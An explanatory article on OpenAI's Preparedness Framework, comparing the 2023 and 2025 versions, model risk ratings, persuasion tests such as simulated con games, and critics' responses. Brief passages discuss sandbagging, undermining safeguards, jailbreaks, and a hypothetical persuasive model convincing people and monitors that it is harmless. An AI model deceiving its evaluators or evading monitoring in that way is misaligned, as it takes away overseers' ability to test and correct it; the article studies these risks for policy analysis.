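# OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework revision and the criticism it drew

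## OpenAI's safety framework before April 2025

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, uses a policy called the Preparedness Framework to test its AI models for dangerous capabilities and decide what protections they need. It published the first version, marked "beta", on 18 December 2023 and replaced it on 15 April 2025. The new version dropped persuasion from the risks it covered, set lighter requirements for most risks from models that act on their own, and reduced the number of risk levels from four to two. It also allowed OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Days before the new version came out, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days.

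People who work on AI policy call such a document a frontier safety framework, "frontier" meaning the most capable models of the day. Each developer writes its own, identifying some harms that its models might make possible and setting a capability threshold for each, the level of ability at which the harm becomes realistic enough to require action. The developer commits to particular protections once tests show that a model has reached the threshold. Because a weak model needs little protection, the developer can put off demanding measures until its own tests show they are needed.

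The arrangement therefore depends on the quality of the measurements, which OpenAI takes itself while having a product to sell. *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025), a paper on AI for cyber offence, lists among its concerns that OpenAI defines and polices its own framework, and that business interests could influence the classifications.

In its update for the UK AI Safety Summit of November 2023, OpenAI announced a dedicated Preparedness team and a forthcoming framework. These would add to existing arrangements, such as a joint board with Microsoft that approved the release of models above a certain capability. Other developers had by then published similar documents called Responsible Scaling Policies.

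### Categories, levels and two scores

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), "the 2023 version" from here on, dealt with catastrophic risk. OpenAI defined this as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or the severe harm or death of many people. It tracked four categories:

- cybersecurity, meaning the use of a model to break into or disrupt computer systems;
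- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, usually shortened to CBRN;
- persuasion, which took in deception and social engineering (talking people into giving up access or secrets);
- model autonomy, which took in a model's ability to copy itself, to adapt, and to do AI research.

OpenAI described these as a minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision, and promised to keep searching for "unknown unknowns" that might need their own category.

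Each category had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. In CBRN, for example, a model that helped existing experts make a known weapon was rated Medium, and one that gave the same help to someone with an introductory biology course was rated High. A model's overall level was its highest level in any category, so a rise in one category was enough to trigger the duties. OpenAI admitted that its thresholds were speculative and expected to refine them. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a blog post that broadly welcomed the document, called it vague in several places and argued that the Critical thresholds were too high, given the harm a mistake at that level could do.

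OpenAI was to give every model two scores in each category, one before mitigations and one after. A mitigation is any measure that lowers the risk from a model. OpenAI's examples included training the model to refuse certain requests, removing dangerous material from its training data, and giving access only to trusted users. For both the pre-mitigation and post-mitigation scores, OpenAI was to run the same evaluations on different versions of the model.

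OpenAI set two rules based on a model's risk score after mitigation. It could release a model only if that score was Medium or lower, and it could keep developing one only if the score was no higher than High. Work that made a model safer was exempt from the second rule. If a model scored Critical before mitigation, OpenAI also wanted dependable evidence that the model would not start Critical-level tasks unless explicitly told to.

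An invented scorecard shows how the parts fit together.

| Category | Before mitigation | After mitigation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity | Medium | Low |
| CBRN | High | Medium |
| Persuasion | Medium | Medium |
| Model autonomy | Low | Low |

Suppose tests on the unprotected model show that it could help a biology undergraduate make a known pathogen into a weapon. OpenAI rates this risk High and may not release the model as it stands. It trains the model to refuse such requests, adds software that blocks dangerous answers, and repeats the tests on the protected version. Now only an expert can get useful help from the model, so the rating falls to Medium. No other risk is rated above Medium after mitigation, so OpenAI may release the model despite its earlier High rating. If the CBRN rating had stayed at High, OpenAI could have continued training the model but not released it. If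 the rating had been Critical after mitigation, OpenAI would have had to stop training too.

The pre-mitigation score still mattered after release. If a model scored High before mitigation, or was forecast to, OpenAI had to tighten its security, because someone who stole the model could bypass the protections on the released product.

OpenAI noted that restricting a release to trusted parties might itself count as an effective mitigation. Limiting access to few enough customers could therefore, in principle, lower a post-mitigation score from High to Medium without changing the model's abilities, so the score depended partly on the release plan.

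### What OpenAI promised to do along the way

Scores need procedures behind them, and several of the promises in the 2023 version became points of dispute later:

- OpenAI would test for the "worst known case". Besides base models with tailored prompts, it would test copies fine-tuned for a particular misuse, with no mitigations in place. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, targeted set of examples. A malicious user with enough access could do the same.
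- It would test before, during and after training, and would test again at every more than twofold increase in effective compute (the computation spent on a model, adjusted for better algorithms) or after a major algorithmic breakthrough.
- Qualified, independent third parties would audit the evaluations and mitigations, either by reproducing the results or by reviewing the method.
- The company would hold safety drills, at a recommended minimum of one a year, to rehearse a fast-moving emergency and to see how its responses held up against the pressures of its own business and culture.
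- The Preparedness team would send a monthly report to the company's leadership, its board of directors and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal panel that weighs the evidence and recommends action.

Some of these commitments were flexible from the start. The SAG chair, OpenAI's leadership or the board could change the monthly schedule. The SAG would decide how often audits took place, and in its worked examples OpenAI added the proviso that "qualified and effective auditors can be found". The compute rule was the most precise because it gave a number, but outsiders could not have checked it because they do not see how much computation a company has used on a model.

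The SAG only advised. OpenAI's leadership appointed its members, and the chief executive or a delegate made the decisions, without the group's participation if necessary. The board could reverse those decisions. OpenAI later reported that in May 2024 the board had set up a Safety and Security Committee with authority to delay a release until its concerns were resolved. Changes to the framework were to go through the same process, and any team that wanted one had to submit the new wording with a summary of the evidence for and against it. These rules did not require OpenAI to show outsiders the case for a change, and *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* reasonably observed that the whole framework relied on people honouring its spirit and not gaming the metrics.

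### The ratings

Outsiders did see the system card, a public report on safety testing that a developer releases with a model. From August 2024, OpenAI's cards included ratings under the framework. The Preparedness team used what it called indicators to match test results to possible risk levels, and the SAG reviewed the data and decided on a level.

| Model | Cybersecurity | CBRN | Persuasion | Model autonomy |
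| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Low | Low | Medium (borderline) | Low |
| o1 family (2024) | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| o3-mini (January 2025) | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| deep research (February 2025) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |

OpenAI rated every model in the table Medium overall, though on very different evidence. GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and speech, narrowly reached that rating. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the company compared articles and chatbots produced by the model with articles by professional writers, and measured how far each moved people's opinions on political topics. The model's output was no more persuasive overall but beat the human articles in three of twelve cases, which just crossed a threshold set in advance. In tests of its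 voice with more than 3,800 participants, the model's audio clips had 78% of the effect of human clips and its live conversations had 65% of the effect of human conversations, so OpenAI rated the voice Low.

GPT-4o raised little concern in the other categories. It was tested on capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string. With ten tries at each, it solved 19% of the high-school challenges, none of the college ones and 1% of the professional ones. It also failed all 100 trials of tasks that tested whether it could copy itself and acquire resources.

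OpenAI raised its CBRN risk rating one level, to Medium, for the o1 models, which it trained to reason at length before answering. The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as medium risk for persuasion and bioweapons* reports that the models could help experts plan the reproduction of a known biological threat, but that OpenAI considered the risk limited because such experts already know a great deal. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that a test on trained experts does not show whether the model could help a novice, which was the deciding question for a High rating.

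The smaller reasoning model o3-mini was the first OpenAI model to be rated Medium for autonomy, because it was better at coding and research engineering. OpenAI (2025) reported in the o3-mini system card that the model still did poorly on tests of real machine-learning research, an ability required for a High rating.

A few weeks later OpenAI released deep research, a tool that browses the web over many steps and writes up what it finds. It was the first to be rated Medium in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) reports that, with twelve tries and no web access, it solved 82% of high-school hacking challenges, 55% of college ones and 47% of professional ones. With web access the professional figure rose to 70%, but much of the rise was spurious because the model had found published solutions. After OpenAI excluded the runs with such hints, the difference between results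 with and without browsing was within the margin of error.

The biology results mattered more for what followed. OpenAI wrote that several evaluations put its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to cross the High threshold in the near future. GPT-4.5, released two days after that card, was OpenAI's largest language model but scored lower on most of these tests. In its system card, OpenAI (2025) reported a score of 2% on the professional hacking challenges and returned the cybersecurity rating to Low.

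The system cards are less clear about whether OpenAI tested the fine-tuned copies it had promised. OpenAI described the pre-mitigation version of o3-mini as a research model trained to be helpful even where the answer would be unsafe. That training removes refusals, but testing the resulting model is a milder test than training a copy for one particular misuse. The GPT-4o and o3-mini cards list custom training among the methods used "where relevant", while the matching sentence in the GPT-4.5 card lists only prompting and scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps). The lists were not exhaustive, so they are weak evidence either way, but readers could not have confirmed from the cards that OpenAI was keeping its promise.

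The separate pre- and post-mitigation scores also made little difference in practice. For o3-mini, the SAG set the post-mitigation levels equal to the pre-mitigation ones, "to err on the side of caution". Deep research stayed at Medium for CBRN after mitigation, even though the mitigated version refused the long-form questions on biological threats so reliably that it scored 0% on the physical steps. The unmitigated version had scored above 20% in every category. Keeping the rating at Medium did not prevent release, since Medium was low enough. None of these five required OpenAI to argue that its safeguards had brought a High model down to Medium so that it could launch. In its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI attributed its earlier confidence to the models' limitations, saying that even without safeguards they had not been capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology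 or cybersecurity.

Ahead of the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, OpenAI published *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, a progress report on promises made at earlier summits. OpenAI restated the deployment and development rules and listed persuasion among the risks it evaluated. It also said it was working on a revised framework, to be published "later this year", with "refinements to our risk thresholds, mitigation strategies, and more", but did not mention dropping a risk category.

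## The rewrite of April 2025 and two readings of it

On 15 April 2025, about two months after that progress report, OpenAI published version 2 of its framework ("the 2025 version" from here on). It addresses capabilities that could lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defined as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI sorted these capabilities into Tracked Categories and Research Categories. It measures Tracked Categories in every release the framework covers and has set thresholds for them that trigger safeguards. A Research Category has no thresholds, but OpenAI must study the risk and a "potential response" to it.

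The revision kept two of the original four risk levels, High and Critical. A model with High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model with Critical capability creates a new kind of route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development.

| Matter | 2023 version | 2025 version |
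| --- | --- | --- |
| Risks with thresholds | Cybersecurity; CBRN; persuasion; model autonomy | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Risks for study only | None | Long-range autonomy; self-replication; sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests); undermining safeguards; nuclear and radiological |
| Persuasion | A tracked risk | Outside the framework, under usage rules and misuse investigations |
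| Unforeseen risks | A standing search for "unknown unknowns" | Periodic review of the categories |
| Levels | Low, Medium, High, Critical | High, Critical |
| Condition for release | A score of Medium or below after mitigation | For a High model, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Condition for further development | A score of High or below after mitigation | For a Critical model, sufficient safeguards during development, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them |
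| Test of the safeguards | The same capability tests, repeated on the protected model | A separate assessment of each safeguard |
| Versions under test | Copies fine-tuned for a particular misuse | Versions that rarely refuse; fine-tuning depends on the access users will have |
| Occasions for testing | Before, during and after training, and at every more than twofold increase in effective compute | Before each covered release, and earlier if OpenAI's forecasts justify it |
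| Outside checks | Independent audits | Third-party tests where OpenAI considers them warranted and feasible |
| Safety drills | At least one a year recommended | Lower priority, in favour of continuous testing of safeguards |
| Rivals' releases | No provision | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards, under conditions |

OpenAI listed twelve key changes in an appendix. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who had broadly welcomed the 2023 version, warned that the list was incomplete. It does omit the end of the compute rule, the looser terms on outside audits and the end of the search for unknown unknowns.

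### OpenAI's case

OpenAI expected its models to become capable of severe harm soon. While a model is too weak to do such harm, capability tests are nearly all the safety work a company needs, because a low score is enough to show that the model isn't dangerous. Once the company knows a model is dangerous, it needs to find out whether its safeguards will work. Building those safeguards takes more planning across the company than running tests does. The 2025 version therefore ends with six pages of example safeguards, ways of checking them and security controls, whereas the 2023 version devoted much of its length to defining and illustrating risk levels.

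OpenAI's second reason was that it could release better models more often, because advances in reasoning sometimes made a major new training run unnecessary. Experts could not spend weeks studying each release. OpenAI therefore planned to test every covered model with "scalable evaluations", which are automated tests with pass marks fixed in advance. It would also commission slower, expert-led "deep dives" to check that the automated tests were measuring the right things. A rule that calls for new tests when effective compute doubles is also poorly suited to progress that doesn't depend on major new training runs.

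OpenAI gave two further reasons for the revision. More companies were building frontier models, and it wanted to share its current methods with them. It had also learned from more than a year of working with such frameworks. This second reason has some support, because in its February update OpenAI (2025) had already linked the revision to the lessons of the past year.

OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels because, it wrote, they "were not operationally involved" in the work. The ratings in the earlier table mostly support this, since a Medium rating triggered no special duty. But Medium had been the highest rating at which a model could be released, so OpenAI needed a new standard and chose the phrase "sufficiently minimize".

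OpenAI was bluntest about its earlier plan to check safeguards by re-running capability tests on the protected model, which it called a "flawed approach". If a model knows how to make a pathogen more dangerous but OpenAI has trained it to refuse such questions, it will refuse everything on a repeat of the test and score close to zero, as deep research did on some of its biology questions. That score shows that the model refuses plain requests, but it is little evidence of how the model would respond to a determined user who words requests to get past the refusals, which is known as jailbreaking. OpenAI had promised in 2023 to look for the worst case in protected models too, which might have covered jailbreaks, but its basic method still tested the model's knowledge rather than its defences.

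Zach Stein-Perlman, a stern critic of OpenAI who tracks AI companies' safety practices on his site AI Lab Watch, agrees with the company on this point. He wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the old method was "totally inadequate" for the same reason.

### Five criteria for tracking a risk

The 2023 version had four categories and no stated test for admitting a fifth. In the 2025 version OpenAI set out five criteria, which it said drew partly on a framework by Meta, the owner of Facebook. A capability becomes a Tracked Category only if the risk it creates meets all of them:

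- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a chain of causes that leads from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests whose results closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could reach the thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in the definition.
- **Net new:** the same actor could not bring about the same outcome, at that scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
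- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once when it happens, or nobody has a feasible way to stop or repair it.

Helping a novice make a biological weapon is the clearest fit. OpenAI can describe the path from a model's advice to an attack, and it has tests for five stages of that path, from the first idea to the release of the agent. An attack could kill thousands before anyone responded. The risk is also new because the model would be helping a novice, whereas trained experts could already do a good deal without one.

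Some grave risks, including nuclear weapons, did not make the list. OpenAI expected nuclear risks to be more severe than radiological ones, but it moved both to the Research Categories, arguing that no one outside a classified setting can fully study how such weapons are made. It also moved self-replication and long-range autonomy there, saying it did not yet understand well enough how they would lead to harm. OpenAI judged that persuasion did not meet the criteria either and removed it from the framework altogether.

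The criteria give outsiders a stated reason for each inclusion that they can dispute, which the 2023 version did not. But a risk can fail the measurability criterion either because it is small or because nobody has worked out how to test for it, and OpenAI treats the two cases alike when it decides whether to set a threshold. Mowshowitz objected that a need for more research does not make a risk go away. He proposed that OpenAI define High and Critical for the Research Categories anyway, rely on qualitative judgement, and treat a suspected High as a High. This would have kept OpenAI obliged to act while tests were being developed, but it would also have caused occasional delays over risks that turned out to be nothing.

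### The two reports

OpenAI replaced the scorecard and its before-and-after ratings with two internal documents. It noted that the policy of Anthropic, a rival developer, already included a similar pair.

The Capabilities Report covers what a model can do. Before a covered release, OpenAI runs its automated tests and sends the results to the Safety Advisory Group, along with anything that affects how to interpret them. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deep dive, which might involve laboratory studies, expert consultations or tests by an outside organisation. The group uses the pass marks only as a guide and may weigh other evidence, such as doubts about whether a test was sound.

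The Safeguards Report covers whether the protections are enough. An invented case shows how OpenAI would fill it in. Take a model that can coach a novice through making a known pathogen:

1. OpenAI lists the ways in which a release could end in an attack. One of them is a jailbreak by a member of the public.
2. It matches safeguards to each route. Against jailbreaks it might train the model to resist them and have a second model watch conversations and block dangerous answers.
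3. It chooses a way to measure each safeguard and a level that counts as good enough. It might, for example, record how much effort hired testers need to extract a useful answer.
4. It estimates the risk that remains and notes the limits of its evidence.

The advisory group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. OpenAI's leadership still makes the decision. OpenAI can also reuse a Safeguards Report. A new model falls outside the framework if an existing report already addresses the risks of any threshold the model might plausibly reach.

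The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* said that OpenAI would publish both reports with each launch. In the framework, OpenAI commits only to releasing information about its results and, for models beyond the High threshold, about its safeguards, and it keeps the right to summarise or redact. System cards therefore contain what OpenAI chose to disclose from the reports.

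The new approach is a better way to find out whether a release is safe than repeating the test, because it focuses on the routes an attacker would actually use. It is also harder for outsiders to check, because OpenAI picks the routes, the measures and the levels, and the framework gives no figure for any of them. Under the 2023 rule, a critic could at least ask whether the protected model scored Medium.

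### The critics' case

In February 2025, OpenAI forecast that its models were close to High in biology. Under the old rule, it could not have released a model at that level until mitigations brought its score down to Medium. In April, OpenAI replaced that rule with a standard that it would interpret itself, and it released o3, its next large reasoning model, directly afterwards. To the critics, OpenAI seemed to be changing its requirements to ones it could meet so that it could keep releasing models.

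They could also point out that the changes in wording all gave OpenAI more discretion. In place of the compute rule and the promised audits, OpenAI would now test during development "if justified by our forecasts and threat models", and work with outside testers if it deemed that a release warranted it. OpenAI could defend each change on its own, and the old commitments had left it some discretion too.

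Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, raised the same worry about timing in a Fortune article, *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). She found it useful that companies shared their thinking, but said it would be a troubling trend if they gave a risk less priority just as their systems approached it.

Her concern does not fit every category. OpenAI kept biology, the category in which its models were closest to a High rating, with a threshold that Mowshowitz thought stronger than before. None of the five models had been rated above Medium in persuasion or autonomy, where OpenAI loosened its duties most, which makes it less likely that the company only wanted to clear obstacles to its next launch. The change in the release rule is better evidence for the critics, since it applied to biology too. Mowshowitz called the new approach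 a large retreat but granted that little had changed in practice, because under both versions OpenAI would respond to a High rating by adding safeguards and then releasing the model.

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) makes an academic version of the critique that goes further than the evidence allows. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues sorted the provisions by how strongly each one directs a decision-maker, from "allows" through "encourages" and "requests" to "demands", and found no demands. They stressed that the chief executive can overrule or bypass the advisory group and controls the resources for testing. They also compared the framework with a catalogue of 24 kinds of AI risk and found that it gave low priority to evaluating 21.

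The account of the chief executive's powers is accurate and important, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI retreated in 2025, because the 2023 version contained the same powers, in places word for word. The count of 21 also shows little, since the catalogue includes unfair discrimination and environmental harm, which a policy on mass-casualty risks would leave to other rules. A voluntary document would probably fail the test of "demands" whatever its wording.

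### Three verdicts

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". According to Goldman and Kahn, he objected that OpenAI no longer had to test fine-tuned copies of its models. The new text does mention fine-tuning, but as an example of what to do if OpenAI releases a model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone could use to run and retrain it. Adler also said he was "overall happy" to see the update, which had probably taken a lot of work and wasn't strictly required.

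Mowshowitz concluded that the new version "still feels on net like a step backwards". His main objection was that OpenAI lists the ways in which something could go wrong and prepares a defence for each, which leaves no defence against dangers nobody has thought of. He accepted that this method can work for models whose abilities people can anticipate. But he thought it would fail against a system more capable than the people drawing up the list, and he regarded such systems as the main reason to have a framework. He also called the text a "trust us" document that leadership could rewrite whenever it became inconvenient. Still, he thanked OpenAI for laying out its plans, approved of starting work on safeguards before the capabilities arrive, and credited the company with being open about how little the document bound it.

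Stein-Perlman judged the new version "clearly better but underspecified and totally inadequate". He found its structure more sensible and welcomed its attention to misalignment (a model pursuing ends its developers did not intend) when OpenAI uses a model internally, a subject the 2023 version covered in one sentence. But he wanted the framework to state how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. He argued that requiring them to "sufficiently minimize" a risk only restates the aim, because that would be the right amount of safety for any model. He preferred the 2023 version in one respect, its emphasis on forecasting when a model would reach a threshold. In his 2023 post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, he had hoped the finished version would have lower thresholds, and in 2025 he still found the Critical level for cybersecurity extremely high.

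Mowshowitz and Stein-Perlman both distrust OpenAI, but they disagree about whether the framework got better or worse. They differ partly on substance, since Mowshowitz wanted to keep persuasion and unknown unknowns and Stein-Perlman was content to lose both. They also differ on how much the old promises were worth. By Stein-Perlman's account, OpenAI had ignored its commitments to independent audits and to fine-tuned testing, so he called the new clause on outside evaluation "weaker but more honest". A reader who accepts that account will fault OpenAI more for ignoring its old commitments than for weakening them in the rewrite. Adler's complaint is strongest if OpenAI had been keeping the promise or might have been made to keep it.

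### Where the readings part

The two sides largely agree on what OpenAI may now do, but they disagree about why it wanted that freedom and how it would use it, so the wording alone cannot settle the dispute. OpenAI's conduct is weak evidence when the framework is easy to follow, since a careful company and a merely commercial one would both follow it. The most informative cases are those where OpenAI would have to delay a launch or lose customers to follow the framework.

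| Point of dispute | Evidence for OpenAI's reading | Evidence for the critics' reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaving out persuasion | Its harms build slowly, and monitoring of users catches them in time | Models gain large persuasive effects, or do damage that monitoring misses |
| Autonomy as a subject for research | Nobody can yet build tests that predict the harm, and OpenAI adds thresholds as the science matures | Usable tests exist and OpenAI sets no thresholds, or models cause harm by acting on their own first |
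| Safeguards in place of a maximum score | OpenAI declares High promptly, and its safeguards withstand independent attack | OpenAI declares High late, or outsiders break the safeguards soon after release |
| The clause on rivals | OpenAI leaves it unused, or uses it openly and proves that its protections remain stronger | OpenAI lowers its protections to match a competitor without saying so |
| Faster, automated testing | Deep dives regularly confirm the automated results | Longer studies find dangerous abilities that the quick tests missed |
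| Discretion for OpenAI's leadership | Leaders accept costly advice from the advisory group and publish their reasons | Leaders overrule the group, or change a rule when it is about to bind |

In the 2025 version, OpenAI also said it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in a forthcoming model called Astra. Eleven days later it was still rewriting the framework, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

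## Whether persuasion belonged in the framework

Persuasion is the only one of the four risks in the 2023 version that OpenAI removed outright. It was also the first category in which OpenAI published a Medium rating, for GPT-4o. Around the time the 2023 version came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence" and that this could have very strange results, according to The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*.

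### The 2023 thresholds

OpenAI defined a model's persuasive ability by the human work it could replace. A one-to-one conversation with a campaigner or a polished podcast can change minds, but both take people a lot of time. Once a model can match that work, anyone with access can get as much of it as they want at almost no cost. Each higher level therefore corresponds to a more effective human persuader.

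| Level | The model is as persuasive as | OpenAI's reason for concern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | A low-quality article | Very little, since such articles are already everywhere |
| Medium | An op-ed in a reputable newspaper, or a conversation with a typical person | Like hiring a huge, cheap, moderately skilled workforce for campaigns or scams |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
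| Critical | No human equivalent: it could get almost anyone to act against their natural interest | A weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

It is a very large step from Medium, the persuasiveness of an ordinary op-ed, to High, that of a "country-wide change agent". Professional canvassers, advertising agencies and the best columnists all fall between the two, and OpenAI didn't say how it would classify a model that matched them. It also didn't say how anyone would measure a country-wide change agent. Someone reading the definitions literally could keep a model at Medium long after it had become more persuasive than most professionals.

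### The tests and their results

For the reasoning model o1, OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) describes four tests. Two used human judges and two were games between AI models.

The first, ChangeMyView, is named after a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to talk them out of it. OpenAI collected posts and persuasive human replies, had its models write their own replies, and asked human evaluators to score each reply from 1 to 5. It converted 3,000 of these evaluations into a percentile. If a model is at the 85th percentile, a random reply from it has an 85% chance of scoring higher than a random human one. OpenAI treated anything above the 95th percentile as clearly superhuman. The evaluators judged how persuasive a reply looked, not whether it had changed their own minds.

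In the second test, people compared two short political messages written for social media and chose the more persuasive one. OpenAI reported how often they chose another model's message over GPT-4o's.

In the third test, MakeMePay, the model plays a con artist and GPT-4o plays its target, who has just received $100 and been instructed to be rational about it. OpenAI ran 1,000 conversations and recorded how often GPT-4o paid and how much of the money it gave away. In the fourth test, MakeMeSay, the model has to get GPT-4o to say a secret codeword without GPT-4o working out what the word is.

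| Model | Percentile against Reddit users | Political messages against GPT-4o | Simulated con: mark paid | Simulated con: share of money taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1 | 80th to 90th | Won 47.1% (before mitigation) | 27% | 4% |
| o3-mini | 80th to 90th | Lost more often than it won | 79% (before mitigation) | 9% (before mitigation) |
| deep research | 80th to 90th | Not reported | 36% | 21% |
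| GPT-4.5 | Not reported | Not reported | 57% | Less than deep research |

OpenAI rated all four models Medium. The Reddit test barely distinguished them, since GPT-4o and every later model tested on it scored in the same range. Results on the political messages were inconsistent. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, published weeks after the one for o1, reports that o1 won 53.3% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, though it had previously lost slightly more than half. Both times OpenAI used the version of GPT-4o then in production, so the baseline may have changed.

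The games separated the models more, but the models ranked differently in each. Deep research took the most money from the simulated mark but succeeded only 24% of the time in the codeword game, worse than GPT-4o itself. GPT-4.5 won that game 72% of the time. In the con, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, it asked for only two or three dollars, so the mark often agreed but handed over less in total. These findings about how AI models treat one another are interesting, but they are weak evidence about people because GPT-4o was the victim every time.

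OpenAI's reasons for rating persuasion risk Medium rather than High also varied between system cards. For o1 and o3-mini, it said the models' writing was about as persuasive as people's but didn't outperform that of top human writers. For deep research, it argued that the tool was too slow, costly and long-winded for a mass campaign, and that a propagandist would choose something cheaper. For GPT-4.5, it reported results only from the two games, called the performance state of the art, and didn't explain in its summary why the rating wasn't High.

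In each of the last two cards, both from February 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was reconsidering how to assess persuasion in the real world, where the risk depends on how an operator personalises material, spreads it, and presents it to people over time. The influence operations it had caught often relied on repeated exposure or emotional reliance. This is a fair criticism of its own tests, but it implies that they could have understated the danger. An obvious response would have been to design better tests, but OpenAI removed the category seven weeks later.

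### Where persuasion went

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company would now handle persuasion through its Model Spec, a restriction on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations into misuse. Under the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, nobody may use its products to manipulate political views. In the investigations, staff look for influence operations among its users and shut them down.

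OpenAI argued in the framework itself that many of the challenges of AI persuasion "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". It said it was contributing to such solutions through, for example, its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, an industry body that sets standards for recording where media came from, and its support for state bills on the same subject in Florida and California. It also said that persuasion risks didn't fit the criteria for inclusion, but not which criterion they failed to meet. It promised to keep studying its models' persuasive and "relational" abilities, including their effect on users' emotional well-being.

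Provenance labels can show that a machine made a video or an image, but the 2023 thresholds concerned how persuasive content is, and a user who chats with a model already knows that it is a machine. The usage rules and investigations address persuasion more directly, but they apply to people who already have access. The 2025 revision removed a rule that could hold back a highly persuasive model before release.

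### Persuasion against the five criteria

Since OpenAI didn't show its working, a reader has to apply the five criteria to persuasion without its help.

Persuasion probably passes the plausibility test. In 2023, OpenAI outlined how it could lead to harm, citing the extraction of secrets and the control of states. A model that can talk almost anyone into anything could persuade an engineer to disable a safety system or an official to start a war. The causal link to such harm is much weaker for a model that merely writes good op-eds.

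Whether the harm is new depends on its scale. Governments ran propaganda campaigns long before 2021 and could hire writers for them. But under the criterion, a harm is new if the same actor could not have caused it at the same scale and cost in 2021. Persuasion qualifies on that reading, because nobody could then hold a separate, patient, well-informed conversation with each of ten million voters for the price of some computing time.

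Severity is harder to establish, because a stolen election may involve no deaths, injuries or huge economic losses, at least at first. The harm that people most often fear from persuasive AI therefore does not clearly fit the definition. The 2023 definition had the same problem, and OpenAI included persuasion anyway. The problem mostly goes away at the old Critical level, because a tool for controlling states could clearly cause thousands of deaths.

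OpenAI's strongest argument for removing persuasion from the framework is that the risk is hard to measure. Its own persuasion tests didn't closely track the potential for severe harm. Even a perfect measure of how much one conversation changes one person's opinion would leave out who runs a persuasion campaign, how many people it reaches, what its opponents do, and whether anyone acts on their new opinion. OpenAI's biology tests use a list of stages, but nobody has a similar list for the collapse of a democracy.

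The last criterion requires harm that is immediate or irreparable. Everyday persuasion doesn't meet it, because opinions usually change slowly and can change back, but extreme forms could. If a propaganda campaign is discovered months before an election, there is time to respond to it, but if it is discovered after the vote, there may be no lawful way to undo the result.

The case for removing persuasion from the tracked list is reasonable and rests mainly on measurement. But OpenAI applied the same standards less strictly to AI self-improvement, which it tracks because a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities "could have hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". Those consequences would also be indirect and would depend on later events that nobody can test in advance.

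The case for leaving persuasion out of the framework altogether is much weaker. OpenAI had just created the Research Categories for capabilities that fail the criteria, and it included nuclear weapons despite the difficulty of studying them. Persuasion seems to be the kind of risk the new list was for, since it is hard to measure and alarming in its extreme form, and OpenAI didn't say why it was unsuitable.

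### The objections, and what OpenAI can say to them

Mowshowitz had thought that including persuasion was one of the best things about the 2023 version, partly because other companies' frameworks lacked it. He accepted that society and other teams at OpenAI could deal with risks at the Medium level, but he argued that no public campaign or content label could cope with a model that convinces almost anyone to act against their own interest. He doubted that society could manage even a model at the High level.

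He guessed that OpenAI had relied on the last criterion, and he thought the company had misjudged what makes a harm irreversible. People can correct a mistake only if they still want to, and the victims of a sufficiently persuasive system may not. He added that such a model could persuade people that it wasn't especially persuasive, and might do the same to other AI systems. This would defeat both monitoring and testing, since they ultimately depend on somebody's judgement.

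Judging from the framework, OpenAI's reply is that it reviews its categories periodically and can add one when it learns something important. No model in 2025 was anywhere near the abilities Mowshowitz described, but a threshold takes very little effort to keep, and its purpose is to make somebody check. Because persuasion is on neither list, the framework schedules no check for it, and OpenAI has made only a general promise to keep studying it.

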